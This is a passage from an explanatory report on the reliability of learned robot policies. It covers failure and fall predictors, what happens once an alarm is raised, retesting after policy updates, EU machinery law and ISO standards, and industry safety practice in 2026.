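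Another monitor, Sentinel, combines a check for erratic movements with a vision-language model that judges whether the task is progressing. According to *Physical AI*, the two together caught 18% more failures than either alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which presents Sentinel, acknowledges that combining detectors can add false alarms and that the system detects failures as they occur rather than before.

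Falls are easier to time because the impact gives a definite end. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a fall predictor for the Unitree G1 humanoid on 65,536 simulated walks with pushes, trips, slips and delays. On another 16,384 simulated walks, it warned of falls an average of 0.41 seconds before impact and wrongly flagged 0.06% of stable states.

The 0.06% false-alarm rate is per check. The predictor makes 50 checks a second, or 180,000 an hour, so at that rate it would raise 108 false alarms an hour. Ordinary walking has far fewer disturbances than the simulated data, so the real figure is probably much lower, but confirming this would require hours of normal use. The predictor raised no false alarms during push tests on the physical robot. The published measures do not include the share of falls it missed.

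*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether Digit, a 1.6-metre two-legged robot, will fall when pushed from behind while standing still. In 200 simulated tests, the system raised no false alarms and gave 1.17 seconds of warning on average. Simulated pushes from the side, which the training data had not covered, raised the false alarm rate to 13%. Further training on side pushes brought the rate back to almost zero, but the part of the system that detects falls then gave less warning for pushes from behind, 1.18 seconds instead of 1.52.

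The physical Digit robot underwent about 13 tests, with a predicted warning of 1.04 seconds. These tests could not measure false alarms because a recovery controller took over after every alarm. If the robot stayed up, nobody could tell whether it would have fallen without help. A laboratory can measure them by sometimes letting the alarm sound without a takeover, with the robot on a slack rope, but this isn't an option in a corridor full of people.

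### A correct alarm with nothing behind it

Predicting a failure in time, like a human supervisor noticing danger in time, helps only if the response then works. If a monitor catches 91% of coming failures in time and the response works half the time, the robot avoids about 46% of them. If no response is available, it avoids none. In the simulated Digit tests, the recovery controller kept the robot standing in 97% of the cases that would have ended in a fall, so the warning was useful.

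A simple response to a predicted failure can make a robot more reliable. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that fits a wrench onto a nut, using a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. An added network estimates whether the current attempt will succeed. When the estimate drops too low, the arm lifts the wrench and tries again. Over 150 trials on the physical arm, this raised the number of successes from 139 to 148.

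Most of that gain was possible without the network. A version that used only elapsed time to decide when to retry succeeded 145 times, and the difference of three trials could easily be chance. The network's clearer benefit was that it interrupted fewer successful attempts. For this task, retrying reliably mattered more than sophisticated prediction, and retrying was harmless because missing a nut with the wrench doesn't damage anything.

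A warning must also leave enough time to respond. A warning of 0.41 seconds is too short for a supervisor who takes 0.8 seconds to react, but long enough for an automatic controller to turn the robot and shield its head. In simulation, Meng and colleagues' protective fall reduced the peak contact force by 68% compared with leaving the walking controller running. On hardware, it produced a 22% lower impulse than letting the joints go soft. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so a robot at the top of a staircase could still tumble down it even if the fall was predicted correctly.

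The alarm and the response can also fail for the same reason. If an overloaded computer delays the camera images, it may delay the recovery controller too. *Physical AI* therefore recommends checking whether the policy and its safeguards share a processor, memory, power supply or estimate of the robot's state. A deployer can test this by slowing the main computer and measuring how long the robot takes to stop.

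### When the policy changes after release

Suppose a robot passes 300 trials in March and receives new network weights in April. The trials tested a controller that the robot no longer runs. The new version may well be better on average, but it can still fail in ways the old one never did, such as swinging a box wide round a corner where people stand.

The monitors can also go out of date. When Meng and colleagues switched to a walking controller with a different gait, they had to retrain the fall predictor because the new movements differed from those it was trained on. The protective fall needed no retraining and still halved the peak contact force in that test.

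Freezing the policy keeps the test results relevant for as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same. But gearboxes wear and tenants move furniture, and a frozen policy also keeps its known faults. Going back to an earlier version is only a partial remedy. *Physical AI* points out that a rollback has to restore a compatible set of software as well as the old weights, and that it may not bring back the old behaviour if the hardware has changed.

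Retesting every update allows improvement but takes time. By the zero-failure bound, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate at no more than about 1%. At two minutes per trial, this takes ten hours, which is manageable for monthly releases but hardly possible for daily ones. Frequent releases also create more chances for an unsafe version to pass by mistake. If the test wrongly passes one unsafe version in 20, and ten unsafe versions are tested over the years, there is about a 40% chance that at least one enters service.

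The retest of a new policy should also cover the monitor, the filter and the backup controller, and should repeat the situations in which earlier versions failed. Robots in a fleet may run different versions for a while, so every log has to record which version was in control. Otherwise, an engineer investigating a collision may study the wrong controller.

A robot with a fixed safety filter can keep learning between tests, because the filter's safety proof holds for any policy as long as its other assumptions hold. But a policy that learns to grip more loosely can drop a box on someone's foot without breaking any limit the filter enforces.

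Learning can also make an imperfect filter less protective, even if the filter itself doesn't change. Say the filter misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the policy proposes ten such commands a day, one gets through about every 100 days. If the policy learns faster, riskier motions and proposes 200 a day, one gets through about every five days. The deployer should therefore track how often the filter intervenes and stop the learning when that rate rises.

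For a robot that works near people, the easiest choice to defend is to freeze the policy between releases and retest each release. Letting the policy learn in service is more reasonable where the effects are small and reversible, for example when Su and colleagues let a policy adjust only how far a gripper opens. Recording data in service and training elsewhere gives much of the same benefit without changing the robot while it works near people.

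### Binding law and voluntary standards

In the European Union, the binding text is Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation. It replaces Directive 2006/42/EC and, as corrected, applies from 20 January 2027, so the older directive still governs new machines in October 2026. Companies planning a release around the changeover should check the consolidated text for later amendments.

Annex III of the regulation sets specific requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves, and must set the limits of the safety functions. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could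 create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. In practice this comes close to requiring that any learning in service take place within fixed safety limits.

An independent body must also take part in the conformity assessment of safety components and embedded systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function, which are listed in Part A of Annex I. This entry might cover a network that decides whether a person is close enough to trigger the brake, but it does not cover a network just because it is learned if the network only plans the arm's path and a conventional scanner and brake protect people. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the entry covers a network that learned before release and has been frozen since.

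An update can also create new legal duties. The regulation treats a physical or digital change as a *substantial modification* if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires further protective measures. Whoever makes such a change generally takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine. A hospital that plans to retrain its delivery robot should first find out whether the retraining would count as a substantial modification.

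ISO 10218 is a voluntary standard, though a contract between two companies can make it compulsory for them. In the 2025 edition, Part 1 covers industrial robots and Part 2 covers their applications, which include the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. Under EU law, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers, once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The manufacturer may also demonstrate conformity in another way.

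The standard covers the safety of the robot and its installation, and sets no required failure rate for learned policies. *Physical AI* stresses that conformity applies to the integrated system under its operating conditions. A proof about a filter or 1,000 successful trials of a policy can support an assessment but cannot replace it. Robots outside industry need other standards, such as ISO 13482 (2014) for personal-care robots. ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance, was still a draft in 2025.

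### Industry practice in 2026

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies on humanoid safety and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social questions. The review also found that standards lag behind the technology.

The technology journalist Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months and considered the rules for them far from ready. He cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, an AI data services company. Cass describes homes with children, pets, clutter and changing light, and estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in the systems they use to learn from failures. This is the view of a company that could profit from selling such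 systems. However, the warning that a polished demonstration reveals little about rare situations agrees with the statistics of testing, since a single flawless run is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%.

According to Business Report, relaying Bloomberg, Nvidia is building a safety system that combines a robot's onboard computing with external sensors, so that one system can step in when another misreads a situation. One component, a framework called Halos, is meant to standardise how robots are tested, validated and monitored. These are company claims without published failure rates. Redundancy helps most when the systems fail for different reasons. If each independently misreads one scene in 1,000, both do so in one scene in a million. If one in ten of those errors has a common cause, such as glare that blinds both cameras, both fail in about one scene in 10,000.

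Cass and Nvidia both want robots to keep improving from data collected in service. Cass argues that a company earns trust by showing this process of learning and correction. Showing it is reasonable evidence that the company finds and repairs faults, but each repair produces a new controller. A buyer should therefore also ask for a release record showing which version each robot runs, which tests that version passed, and what happened to the failures that led to the update.
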